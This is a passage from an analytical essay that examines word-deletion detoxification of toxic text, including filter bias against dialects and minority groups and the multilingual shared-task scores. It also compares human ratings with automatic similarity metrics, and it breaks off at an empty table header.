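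They also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but generally worse, and the decline was greater for African American English, especially in staying on topic.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and abusive comments often mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names of these minorities as signs of toxicity. A person writing a word list can avoid part of this problem by leaving out "gay" and "Muslim". But the C4 list contained "sex", a word that also appears on pages about health and law.

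### Newer filters

Developers have adopted more elaborate filters since GPT-2, but these still affect groups unevenly. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The strategies reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data.

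The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared two word lists, two toxicity classifiers and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The researchers started with about 103,000 web documents and looked at sentences that at least one word list or classifier had flagged. Within that set, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

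These percentages show that the list accounted for more of the flags in some groups than in others. They are not the chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person gets flagged, because every sentence in the set had already triggered a flag. The other word list, which concentrates on racist and misogynist slurs, had the opposite tendency, with 3.5% for transgender and 5.7% for cisgender mentions. The researchers attribute this to its lack of vocabulary associated with transgender people. The bias therefore depends on which words a list contains, so editing the list could reduce it.

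Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the word lists and classifiers flagged. They kept 16 sentences because they contained first-person testimony, which deletion damages when someone reports abuse. Other common reasons were practical information and political opinion. The 88.5% is probably not typical of flagged web text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Two students are also a small panel, though they agreed 85% of the time.

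### Suggestions and blocked messages

Defenders answer the charge of censorship by leaving the choice to the writer. In the ethics statement of their study of nine languages, Dementieva and colleagues write that platforms should ideally offer detoxified text "as suggestions, rather than forced corrections". A writer shown a distorted suggestion such as "Only trust this bank" can then reject it before anyone else reads it.

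This answers the charge of censorship for a single message, provided that the platform leaves the choice to the writer. It does less about distortion, since a suggestion that reverses the meaning helps no one. It also still affects some groups more than others, because if a list matches one dialect more often than another, its speakers will face more prompts to change how they write. Xu and colleagues describe a related harm, in which speakers of African American English have to switch to White-aligned English before language software works properly for them.

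Defenders can also compare deletion with blocking the message, which is what platforms usually do. The business software company ServiceNow documents a profanity filter for support chats that withholds a support worker's whole message from the customer if it contains a forbidden keyword. The filter marks the word in the transcript and can also alert a manager if the worker uses forbidden keywords too often.

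Deleting one word is a small restriction compared with switching off chat, which a platform may also do. In *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, Al Shouk (2026) reported in November that Roblox had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

Deletion removes fewer words than blocking a whole message, as its defenders say, and it is the milder measure when the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning. But when the meaning changes, deletion can be harsher because it misrepresents the author, which blocking doesn't do. For the bank's critic, silence would be better than an accidental endorsement.

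### From masking to rewriting

In March 2026, Roblox moved from hash marks to an AI system that replaces a player's message with a politer version when the player swears in a game's chat. Roblox gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which becomes "Hurry up!". Delete would produce the same result if "tf" were on its list. The warning about the monster is harder, because the sentence needs a new ending.

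Detection has also moved beyond word lists. Small specialised models check messages first and pass uncertain cases to much larger models, which are better at using context. This helps catch respelled words, which a fixed list can miss. Roblox acknowledges that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly" and limits the feature to profanity. Swearing still counts as a violation, so players who keep doing it face the same penalties as before.

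The defenders advise offering suggestions, but the system gives the sender no say in the new wording. It does notify everyone in the chat that the text has been rephrased. The notice doesn't show what the sender typed, though, so other players have to trust that the new version is faithful.

Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* grants that parents may welcome the feature, but warns that governments could use the same technique to push online discussion towards conformity. A system could change a comment's substance as well as its tone, and show the changed version only to other people, so the author would never know. Roblox's notice guards against this, and a platform using Delete could add a notice just as easily.

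## Whether deletion makes a text pass a toxicity classifier

Delete often fails to make a text pass a toxicity classifier. In the 2021 Russian study, the classifier still rated most of Delete's outputs as toxic. The 2024 and 2025 shared tasks evaluated Delete in fifteen languages, and in many of them deletion changed the classifier's rating only slightly. Critics say that Delete damages a text's meaning while making it look clean to a classifier, but these results weaken the second claim.

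### The 2024 measure

For the 2024 task, Dementieva and colleagues trained one classifier for all nine languages. They started from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and trained it further on 5,000 texts per language, half toxic and half neutral. These texts came from the same kinds of collections as the benchmark's toxic sentences, but none were used in the benchmark itself. The classifier scored each output from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic) without comparing it with the input. STA is the average score over 600 test sentences in each language.

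The organisers published STA for Delete and for the human references, but only the joint score for Duplicate. Duplicate's content similarity is always 1, so its joint score depends only on STA and fluency, which in 2024 measured how many short letter sequences a text shared with the human reference. If the unchanged text resembles the reference about as closely as Delete's output does, dividing Duplicate's joint score by Delete's fluency gives a rough estimate of its STA. In English that is 0.061/0.691, or about 0.09. As a check, the same method gives 0.13 for Chinese, and one team that returned its Chinese texts almost unchanged had an STA of 0.129.

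| Language | Unchanged text (estimate) | Delete | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.09 | 0.662 | 0.864 |
| Arabic | 0.38 | 0.597 | 0.795 |
| Amharic | 0.45 | 0.539 | 0.893 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 0.479 | 0.875 |
| German | 0.36 | 0.454 | 0.809 |
| Ukrainian | 0.04 | 0.423 | 0.877 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 0.384 | 0.266 |
| Russian | 0.07 | 0.372 | 0.887 |
| Hindi | 0.05 | 0.146 | 0.367 |

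Deletion raised the score in every language. On these estimates, it closed nearly half the gap between the unchanged texts and the human references, averaged over the nine languages. But Delete scored above 0.5 in only three of them, and in Amharic the unchanged texts already had most of that score. Delete had the lowest STA of all the systems with detailed results in every language except Chinese and Amharic, although critics accuse the method of targeting the classifier's score.

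The gap in classifier scores between Delete and the best systems may overstate the difference in how toxic their outputs were. The organisers had released the classifier and kept a public leaderboard, and they suspected that some teams had tuned their systems to the metrics. Team SmurfCat, for example, generated several candidate rewrites and chose among them using the similarity and toxicity models, and Team MarSanAI used the toxicity classifier as the reward when training its system. Delete doesn't use the classifier, so its score can't be inflated in this way.

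### The 2025 measure

For 2025, Dementieva and colleagues trained a new classifier for fifteen languages and changed the scoring rule. The classifier now estimates a probability of toxicity for the input, the output and the human reference. The output scores zero if its probability is higher than the input's and one if it is lower than the reference's. Between these limits, the score depends on the output's probability, but the organisers give no formula.

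Suppose that the classifier puts an input at 0.95 and its human reference at 0.10. An output at 0.97 scores zero, because it looks worse than the original, and an output at 0.05 scores one. An output at 0.40 falls between the limits. (All these numbers are invented.)

Under this rule, the human references score 1.0 in every language by construction. Unchanged text never scores zero, because it can't be rated more toxic than itself. Duplicate, which leaves the text unchanged, had STA scores from 0.516 to 0.744. A score of 0.65 may therefore mean that deletion achieved almost nothing, so the table also gives Delete's gain over Duplicate.

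| Language | Duplicate | Delete | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.533 | 0.826 | 0.293 |
| Chinese | 0.630 | 0.831 | 0.201 |
| Ukrainian | 0.516 | 0.707 | 0.191 |
| Russian | 0.525 | 0.663 | 0.138 |
| French | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.129 |
| Arabic | 0.680 | 0.788 | 0.108 |
| Tatar | 0.661 | 0.764 | 0.103 |
| Italian | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.100 |
| Spanish | 0.700 | 0.795 | 0.095 |
| Hindi | 0.539 | 0.630 | 0.091 |
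| Hebrew | 0.663 | 0.715 | 0.052 |
| Hinglish | 0.601 | 0.631 | 0.030 |
| German | 0.630 | 0.657 | 0.027 |
| Amharic | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.020 |
| Japanese | 0.530 | 0.531 | 0.001 |

Delete's highest score was in Italian, where Duplicate already scored 0.744. English and Chinese are the only languages where deletion closed more than half the gap between Duplicate's score and the maximum score, and in Chinese it closed just over half. Deletion raised the score by an average of about 0.11 across the fifteen languages.

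Languages with longer word lists tended to gain more. The five with fewer than 400 entries gained 0.03 on average, the five with 400 to 1,300 entries gained 0.10, and the five with more than 3,000 gained 0.19. The pattern is loose, and the fifteen languages also differ in grammar and in where their test sentences came from. Russian has by far the longest list but gained less than English, Chinese or Ukrainian.

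### When a few words decide the verdict

Deletion can work well on a classifier because a few words often determine its label. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) built a detoxification method on this fact in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*. A counterfactual here is a version of a text changed just enough to flip the classifier's label from toxic to non-toxic.

The program first estimates how much each word contributes to the toxic label. It then hides one of the most important words, and a language model fills the gap with something else. The program repeats this until the classifier labels the text non-toxic, favouring versions that stay close to the original. In one example, it replaced the f-word with "hell" and "you" with "they". The second change was unnecessary. To catch such cases, a final step identifies which changes mattered and repeats the search on those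 words.

The researchers tested the method on three English datasets of texts that a classifier had labelled toxic. A second classifier, which played no part in the rewriting, labelled 95.1% of the outputs non-toxic for a collection of everyday slights, 87.6% for hateful posts from various websites, and 82.9% for DynaHate, a set of hateful comments that are hard for classifiers to detect. Even on DynaHate, the method changed five tokens or fewer in about 95% of the first drafts.

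This supports the idea that removing a few words can make a text pass a classifier, but it is indirect evidence about Delete. Bhan and colleagues replaced words instead of removing them. More importantly, their program uses a classifier to identify which words matter, while Delete uses a fixed list. Delete can change the classifier's result only if its list contains the words that the classifier relies on.

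Harmless words can also raise a toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues found that mentions of identity groups caused many of a classifier's false alarms, so a sentence that contains both a swear word and "gay" may still be classified as toxic after the swear word is deleted. Adding "gay" to the list of words to delete could fix the score, but it would also remove a word that says whom the sentence is about.

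### Words that the program fails to match

According to Dementieva and colleagues, the annotator who built the Japanese test set used a public keyword list to search for potentially toxic sentences, and Delete's Japanese lexicon comes from the same list. Nearly every test sentence should therefore contain something for Delete to remove, so a short list with few matches probably doesn't explain the Japanese result.

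The likely cause is how the program looks for matches. Japanese writers don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces will treat a long stretch of text as one word and find no match. The matching experiment by Totok and colleagues supports this explanation. In Japanese, their whole-word rule did much worse than cutting only the matching characters, and it got exactly the same joint score as the official Delete baseline.

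The Ukrainian results are similar. Delete's STA in 2024 was only 0.423, even though the organisers chose tweets that contained words from a dictionary of Ukrainian obscenities and put the same dictionary into Delete's lexicon. The weaker whole-word rule again reproduced the official joint score, so the official program evidently misses words that contain an obscene string but don't match an entry exactly, such as prefixed or inflected forms.

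Some of Delete's poor results come from a crude implementation, and a better matching rule would help. A word list can also improve the output of a trained model. A 2025 competition entry from the same team as the matching experiment used the strong mT0 baseline, a multilingual model trained for detoxification in nine languages other than Japanese and Tatar, and added a step that replaces words from a vocabulary. STA rose from 0.740 to 0.905 in Japanese and from 0.779 to 0.868 in Tatar.

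Better matching won't help with words missing from the list, and each online community has its own toxic words. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) tested how well methods for finding toxic passages work on text from a different source than their training data. The error analysis suggested that language models found fewer of the explicitly toxic words than lexicons did, even though the models can use context. The models also tended to flag the target of an insult along with the insult.

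### Toxicity without a toxic word

Even a perfect list of toxic words can't detoxify a sentence whose hostility doesn't lie in any particular word. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how common such sentences are. The study used about 11,000 English news-site comments that at least half of the original raters had found toxic. Three crowdworkers read each comment and highlighted the words that made it toxic. The researchers counted a passage, or span, as toxic if at least two of the three had marked it.

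About 5,000 of the comments had no toxic span. One reads "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". It is hostile to a group of people, but no single word makes it hostile, so Delete would return it unchanged.

Nearly half of the toxic comments had no agreed span, but much of that share could reflect disagreement among annotators rather than implicit toxicity. Some comments had no agreed span because the annotators marked different words, and others because they saw nothing toxic. When the researchers gave 87 of the comments to five annotators each, a majority found only 51 of them toxic. The remaining 41% is close to the share of comments without a span.

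The toxic spans that annotators did agree on averaged seven characters, about the length of one word, in comments that averaged 208. In almost all comments, these spans covered less than half of the text, and usually less than a fifth. If toxicity is so concentrated, deleting it should leave most of the comment intact.

But the remaining text can still be hostile. In one comment, the writer tells someone that "Survival of the fittest would not have produced you", says that welfare and food stamps support their "weak blood", and ends with "Loser". The annotators agreed on only two toxic spans, "weak blood" and "Loser". Deleting them leaves the claim that this person would have died out if the state hadn't fed them. A classifier that relies on individual words might give the shortened comment a better score, but one that represents the whole sentence well should still call it toxic. In that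 case, Delete's failure to pass is the correct result.

The same study tested how well simple word lists find toxic spans. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged text that is toxic with the share of toxic text that is flagged, up to a maximum of 100.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | 7.3 |
| List of words from hateful passages in another dataset | 10.6 |
| List of words from toxic spans in the training comments | 41.0 |
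| Best trained model | 63.0 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues conclude that word lists are poor at finding toxic spans because whether a word is toxic depends on its context. One comment they cite begins by doubting whether "people are dumb" is the best description. The annotators marked nothing in it, since the writer is discussing the phrase, not insulting anyone. Even the best model flagged part of the comment, and a list containing "dumb" would also flag part of it.

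These scores probably understate how well Delete's lists can work. The researchers compiled both lists automatically from every word that appeared in a marked passage, so the lists presumably contain many ordinary words that a human editor would have removed. The scoring also heavily penalizes methods that flag too much, because flagging even one word in a comment with no agreed span earns zero, and nearly half of the comments had no agreed span.

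The detoxification benchmarks contain less implicit toxicity than these comments, because their organisers tried to exclude it. The Hebrew test set, for example, includes only sentences that a language model had labelled explicitly offensive. Delete's classifier scores would therefore probably be worse on ordinary toxic comments than in the tables above.

### When the classifier is wrong

A low STA doesn't always mean that a text is toxic. The clearest evidence is the 2024 human references, which scored only 0.266 in Chinese and 0.367 in Hindi. Other people had checked that the Chinese rewrites were non-toxic, and in a separate evaluation annotators judged nearly all the references in both languages less offensive than the originals. The classifier was evidently wrong about most of them. Dementieva and colleagues say that, given the Chinese results, the robustness of the automatic metrics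 needs further study.

The way the organisers chose the Chinese sentences may explain part of the failure. The sentences came from social media posts about gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues, and the organisers kept only those that another classifier had scored above 0.978 for toxicity. A faithful rewrite removes the abuse but keeps the subject, so if the classifier has learned to treat the subject itself as a sign of toxicity, it will penalise the rewrite.

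Delete scored 0.384 on the same Chinese sentences, better than the careful human rewrites. Chinese is the only language where Delete fits the critics' description in this way. But 0.384 is still a low score, and it reflects the classifier more than Delete.

The classifier also makes the opposite mistake of passing toxic text. Its estimates for unchanged text in 2024 were about 0.45 in Amharic and 0.36 in German, although human annotators had selected all those sentences as toxic and suitable for rewriting. Some may have been only mildly rude, but when the originals already score this well, deletion has little room to show an effect. Delete's small gains in these two languages therefore have at least two possible causes: a short word list and a classifier that missed much of the toxicity in the originals.

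The 2025 rule makes the classifier's errors on the references harder to see. Because the references always score 1.0, wrongly rating them as toxic no longer lowers their score, but makes it easier for other outputs to score well. For example, if the classifier gives a harmless Chinese reference a toxicity rating of 0.80, an output rated 0.75 gets full marks, even though that rating means it is probably toxic. This may partly explain why Delete's score in Chinese rose from 0.384 to 0.831 between the two editions, though the new classifier may also have been better.

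A high STA also doesn't mean that a system has done anything useful. In the 2024 German results, one team's outputs scored 0.815 for non-toxicity, almost the same as the human references, but only 0.222 for similarity to the input. The low similarity didn't affect the non-toxicity score because the classifier wasn't given the original sentences.

Bhan and colleagues warn that an unreliable classifier can wrongly certify a text as detoxified. They add that a malicious writer could use a detoxification tool to find small changes that get a hateful message past a filter. They recommend retraining classifiers often because hostile writers switch to neutral-looking terms. Delete's word lists need frequent updates for the same reason.

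## Whether people find that deletion loses meaning

The toxicity classifiers in the shared tasks don't measure whether a text keeps its meaning after deletion, but people can judge this by reading both versions. In English, raters found that Delete had changed the meaning of 37% of texts in one evaluation and of more than half in another. In Russian, the figures were 25% and 29%. In German, Chinese, Hindi and Amharic, raters found almost no loss of meaning, in some cases probably because Delete had removed very little.

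### How people rated the outputs in 2024

Dementieva and colleagues based the final ranking of the 2024 task on human judgement. They drew 100 toxic texts at random from the test set in each of nine languages. Crowd workers on Toloka, a platform that pays people for small online tasks, rated the human references and the outputs of 17 teams and three baselines, which included Delete but not Duplicate. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) reports that the dataset of ratings covers 16,600 pairs of texts and that the annotators were native speakers.

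Separate projects covered the three demands:

- **Toxicity.** Workers saw the original and the output in random order and chose the more offensive one, or neither. A vote for the original counts as 1, a vote for the output as 0, and "neither" as 0.5.
- **Meaning.** Workers saw the original followed by the output and answered yes (1) or no (0) to whether the two mean the same.
- **Fluency.** Workers saw one text at a time and said whether it was intelligible and correct, with "partially" as a middle option. An output scores 1 if its rating is at least as good as the original's, and 0 otherwise.

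Because "neither" earns half a point, a text that nobody changed should score about 0.5 for toxicity. Let $a$ be the share of votes that call the original more offensive and $b$ the share that call the output more offensive. Then

$$\mathrm{STA} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

so $2\,\mathrm{STA} - 1$ gives the net share of votes for an improvement. One team's Chinese outputs confirm the zero point. They were almost identical to the inputs, and they scored 0.511 for toxicity and 1.000 for meaning.

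The question also measures relative toxicity. An output that loses one of its two obscenities can win every vote and still be toxic.

The fluency rule is also lenient. Many originals are careless social media posts, and if workers rate both a misspelt original and an output with a missing noun "partially" correct, the output gets full marks.

Unlike the automatic joint score, the published human joint score equals the product of the three averages in each language, so readers can't tell from it how many individual texts passed on all three criteria.

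Workers could rate texts only after getting at least 65% of the answers right in a 20-task training round and again in a 10-task exam. That threshold is low for a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets half the answers right. The organisers also gave more weight to workers who did well on control questions, and banned anyone who repeatedly finished a page in under 15 seconds. With only 100 texts per language, a meaning score of 0.63 has a margin of error of nearly 0.10 either way, so small differences between systems mean little.

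### What counts as the same meaning

Detoxification changes a text on purpose, so raters need to know which changes to accept. *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) gives the guidelines for the 2022 Russian competition. Under these guidelines, an output matches its input if it fully preserves the content, apart from changes that detoxification makes inevitable, such as replacing "idiot" with "person" or "individual".

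Under the guidelines, raters should otherwise count an output as different in meaning if its main intent has changed (from "I want to go out" to "I want to sleep"), if part of the content is missing (from "I want to eat and sleep" to "I want to eat"), or if it makes no sense. An output that is still toxic can match perfectly, because raters are supposed to judge meaning and toxicity separately.

Under these rules, deleting "damn" from "the damn bus is late again" is harmless. The output "You are an" should fail because it makes no sense, even though only insults were deleted. "I'm adding you to a list" is harder to classify because deleting "buttheads" could count as either an unavoidable change or a loss of content.

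The exception for "idiot" favours Delete. Read literally, it would make "You are a person" equivalent to "You are an idiot", although the original claim is gone. Critics who regard an insult as part of the message would therefore expect human raters' meaning scores to be too high.

The 2024 question was similar, but in its short description workers were asked only to check whether the two meanings "are close or not". They could only answer yes or no. In one English pair shown to workers, "still standing up for your lying crazy leader who loves himself" became "still defending their lying and selfish leader", which drops "crazy" and changes "your" to "their".

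### Delete's scores in nine languages

The table gives Delete's human scores from 2024, with the meaning score of the human references for comparison.

| Language | STA | SIM | FL | Joint score | SIM of human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.848 | 0.630 | 0.880 | 0.470 | 0.960 |
| Russian | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.880 | 0.490 | 0.830 |
| Spanish | 0.685 | 0.830 | 0.970 | 0.551 | 0.890 |
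| Ukrainian | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.597 | 0.980 |
| Arabic | 0.750 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.673 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.990 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.574 | 0.920 |
| Chinese | 0.693 | 0.990 | 0.620 | 0.425 | 0.990 |
| Amharic | 0.661 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.628 | 0.990 |

The English results give the critics their strongest support. Delete ranked below the human references and every other system on all three measures. Workers thought that 37 of its 100 outputs had a different meaning from the original, compared with 4 of the human references. The automatic similarity score for Delete's English outputs was 0.956, which does not reflect such a loss.

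A sentence from the English toxicity project suggests how deletion loses meaning. The original is "I am Nancy and I like to fuck up people's fun", and the human version replaces "fuck up" with "ruin". Deleting the obscenity would leave "I like to up people's fun", which has lost its main verb. Another original, about "getting my ass kicked" by practice tests, would become "getting my kicked", which is also ungrammatical, but a reader can still tell that the tests went badly.

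English is an outlier. Delete scored nearly as low in Russian, at 0.750, but that was only 8 points below the human references, 17% of which workers also rejected. The gap was 6 points in Spanish and 11 in Ukrainian. Delete equalled the references in Arabic and Chinese, and beat them by 7 points in German.

Chinese is the only language where Delete kept the meaning but did badly on fluency. Inconsistent ratings probably account for much of its low score of 0.620, which suggests that more than a third of the outputs were less fluent than the originals. The team that returned its Chinese texts almost unchanged scored only 0.730, and a near-copy can hardly be much less fluent than its source. The remaining gap of 11 points could be real damage that didn't stop readers from understanding the text, though with only 100 texts it could also be partly chance.

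The perfect meaning score in Amharic is weak evidence too. Amharic workers gave meaning scores of at least 0.94 to 13 of the 19 sets of texts they rated, including one that scored only 0.610 for fluency. They were either unusually lenient or unusually good at understanding broken sentences.

### How a list that matches little protects meaning

Texts that a program leaves unchanged keep their meaning, which raises its meaning score. If a word list matches 20 of 100 texts and deletion ruins the meaning of 10 of those, the meaning score is still 0.90, although half of the edited texts have lost their meaning. If workers find all 20 edited texts less offensive and see no difference in the other 80, the toxicity score is 0.60.

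The German toxicity score is almost exactly the same, at 0.591. On balance, only about 18% of the votes favoured an improvement, so most German texts can't have changed much, and a high meaning score was nearly guaranteed. That score, 0.990, is higher than the human references' only because the people who wrote the references had to remove the toxicity.

The next table compares the size of each word list with the human results. It uses the organisers' figures, though they didn't make this comparison. The third column is $2\,\mathrm{STA} - 1$, and the last is the share of texts whose meaning workers thought had changed.

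| Language | Entries in the list | Net votes for "less toxic" | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 141,000 | 49% | 25% |
| Ukrainian | 7,360 | 42% | 13% |
| Chinese | 3,840 | 39% | 1% |
| English | 3,390 | 70% | 37% |
| Spanish | 1,200 | 37% | 17% |
| Arabic | 430 | 50% | 8% |
| German | 247 | 18% | 1% |
| Amharic | 245 | 32% | 0% |
| Hindi | 133 | 35% | 3% |

Longer word lists are associated with greater loss of meaning. Deletion lost the meaning of 19% of texts on average in the five languages with more than 1,000 entries, and 3% in the four with shorter lists. In English, deletion reduced toxicity the most and also lost the most meaning. Critics can reasonably argue that English comes closest to a full test of the method, because the program found most of the toxic words in the English texts.

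The short lists still made text less toxic, with an average net improvement of 34%, compared with 47% for the longer lists. They therefore achieved about 70% of the detoxification with about a sixth of the loss of meaning. If meaning had survived only because the program did nothing, detoxification should have fallen by a similar proportion.

One possible reason is that a short list contains mostly common obscenities, which often add only emphasis, while a long one also includes insults that are part of the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this. Differences in grammar and in how strict the raters were could also produce the pattern.

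Dividing the loss by the net improvement gives the number of texts that lost their meaning for each one that became less toxic. In English and Russian, this ratio was about one to two, and in Spanish it was only slightly lower. It was just under one to three in Ukrainian, about one to six in Arabic, and below one to ten in German, Hindi, Chinese and Amharic. These ratios are crude, because a text can lose its meaning without becoming less toxic, and a few rating errors would greatly change the smaller ones.

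Chinese is the clearest exception to the link between list size and loss of meaning. Its list is the third longest, and part of it comes from the same research project as the test sentences. The organisers also kept only sentences with one to five toxic words, and only if those words made up less than half of the text. The program therefore probably had something to delete in many of them, and the net improvement of 39% suggests that it did. Yet workers thought that only one text had changed its meaning. They gave several other systems meaning scores of 0.60 or less, so they weren't just approving everything. The case for deletion is stronger in Chinese than in German, because in Chinese it made a visible difference and readers still recognised the message.

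Arabic is another exception to the pattern. Its word list had only 430 entries, yet Delete achieved the second-largest improvement of the nine languages and kept meaning as well as the human references did. The organisers wrote much of the list, which suggests that the choice of words matters more than their number.

### Why Delete outscored a trained model

Delete's joint score averaged 0.560 over the nine languages, compared with 0.541 for the organisers' mT5 baseline, a multilingual text-generation model that they trained on 400 pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences per language. Delete scored higher than mT5 in six languages and lower in English, German and Chinese. Dementieva and colleagues take this as a sign that multilingual models don't handle toxicity equally well in every language.

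The averages of the three measures show where the lead came from.

| Baseline | STA | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.706 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| mT5 | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.910 |

Workers found the outputs of Delete and mT5 equally fluent. mT5 removed more toxicity but changed the meaning of 30% of the texts, compared with 12% for Delete. A weak rewriting model can therefore lose meaning more often than deletion does. Eleven of the 17 teams had a higher average joint score than Delete, so the comparison with mT5 is weak evidence about better models.

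The scoring rule also makes Delete look better than it is. Unchanged text should get about 0.5 for toxicity and close to 1 for both meaning and fluency, which gives a joint score of about 0.5. Delete's average is only slightly higher, and its English score is 0.470, so leaving the English texts unchanged would have scored better than deleting words from them.

Replacing STA with $2\,\mathrm{STA} - 1$, so that unchanged text scores zero, reverses the order. mT5's joint score then averages 0.46 and Delete's 0.32, and mT5 leads in all nine languages. Delete's higher joint score under the original rule therefore depends on giving half marks to texts that nobody thought were less toxic. Its better score for meaning doesn't depend on this rule, though it does benefit from the texts that Delete left unchanged.

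### Stricter ratings from 2022

In two evaluations from 2022, raters judged the toxicity of each output without comparing it with the original. Both evaluations report a joint score, the share of outputs that met all three criteria, so the results show how often Delete produced non-toxic but damaged text.

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, tested English systems on 200 sentences. Six natural language processing researchers rated the outputs, with three judging each one. The Russian ratings come from a competition that *RUSSE-2022* (2022) describes as the first in detoxification to offer both parallel training data and manual evaluation. Between 10 and 12 crowd workers judged each item, and experts settled the roughly 3% of cases that remained uncertain. An output counted as toxic if it contained open aggression or swear words, but sarcasm and covert aggression were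 allowed. As in 2024, it only had to be at least as fluent as the original.

| System | STA | SIM | FL | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, English | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 |
| Delete, Russian | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Duplicate, Russian | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

In English, 78.5% of Delete's outputs were non-toxic, but only 21% were also fluent and faithful. The other 57.5% were non-toxic but disfluent, unfaithful or both, which is the flaw critics see in the method. In two of the study's examples, deletion removed the word that expressed the writer's opinion. "Your types of examples are idiotic" became "your types of examples are", and a sentence that called the economies of Venezuela and Iraq "still shit" was left with only "still" from that phrase.

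These scores are much lower than the English ones from 2024, especially for fluency (0.365 against 0.880), at least partly because the rating rules differed. The English raters in 2022 simply judged each output fluent or not, whereas in 2024 an output only had to be as fluent as the original. The raters, the sentences and possibly the word lists also differed, so the two studies can't establish the exact rate of loss, though both found a large one.

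English sentences that failed on meaning evidently tended to fail on fluency too. If the three results were independent, only 13% of the outputs would have passed on all counts (0.785 × 0.445 × 0.365), but 21% did. One would expect this if deletion either removes an optional swear word cleanly or takes out a word that the sentence needs for both its grammar and its meaning.

Logacheva and colleagues write that Delete received the lowest manual score, but in their own figures condBERT, which replaces toxic words, scored lower. It received 0.15 overall and only 0.250 for meaning. It turned the "idiotic" examples into "very interesting" ones, which is arguably worse than leaving the word out.

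In Russian, by contrast, Delete failed mainly because 61% of its outputs were still toxic. Another 23% were non-toxic but had lost meaning or fluency. Only 16% met all three criteria, 5 percentage points more than for Duplicate.

The share of Russian texts that passed was also below the 20% expected if the results for toxicity, meaning and fluency were independent. Texts that the program left unchanged kept their meaning and fluency but usually failed on toxicity, while those it cleaned were more likely to lose meaning or fluency. The average meaning score of 0.71 therefore overstates how much meaning survived in the texts that deletion detoxified.

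Raters often disagreed about meaning. Researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the meaning question, alpha was 0.67 among the researchers who rated the English outputs, but only 0.448 among the Russian crowd workers. Experts who answered the same Russian question agreed hardly more, at 0.458, so careless workers can't be the main reason. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that the task itself is subjective. They also found that three ratings per item left about 10% of the labels wrong, while ten ratings cut the errors for toxicity and meaning to 3% or less. The 2024 organisers reproduce settings for English that assigned three workers to each item. A 10% error rate could erase the difference between Delete and the human references in Russian or Spanish, but not the 33-point gap in English.

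## Whether automatic measures can see the lost meaning

In the 2024 English results, Delete had the highest automatic similarity score of all 21 entries (0.956) but the lowest score from human raters (0.630). The raters judged that 96% of the human-written references preserved the original meaning, yet the references' automatic similarity score was only 0.820, lower than that of 15 other entries. Anyone who relied on the automatic score would have concluded that deletion preserves meaning better than careful rewriting.

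Delete is an extreme case, but the two scores were only weakly related across the whole English table. Their correlation over the 21 entries comes to about 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Without Delete it rises to about 0.32, which is still low.

### Why a deleted text scores so well

Dementieva and colleagues measured similarity with LaBSE (language-agnostic BERT sentence embedding). Its developers trained this model to give a sentence and its translation nearby vectors, so one model can serve many languages. The score for a toxic text $x$ and an output $y$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

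$$\mathrm{SIM}(x,y) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A much cruder vector shows why deletion does well on such a measure. It has one dimension for each word, set to 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. If a program deletes $k$ of the $n$ different words in a sentence, the cosine between the old and new versions is $\sqrt{(n-k)/n}$. Removing one of ten different words gives 0.95, whichever word it is.

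On this measure, "Only idiots trust this bank" and "Only trust this bank" have a similarity of 0.89, although they give opposite advice. The faithful rewrite "Nobody sensible trusts this bank" shares only two of its five words with the original, so it scores 0.40.

LaBSE, by contrast, takes context into account and places synonyms close together, so it would presumably rate the rewrite well above 0.40. But a deleted text keeps nearly all the original words in their original order, and judging by the published scores, this seems to affect LaBSE's rating more than the loss of one important word does.

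The 2024 measure was also biased against rewriting because it compared each output with the toxic original. An output could get a lower similarity score just by becoming less toxic, which is the purpose of the task.

| Language | Delete, automatic | Delete, people | References, automatic | References, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
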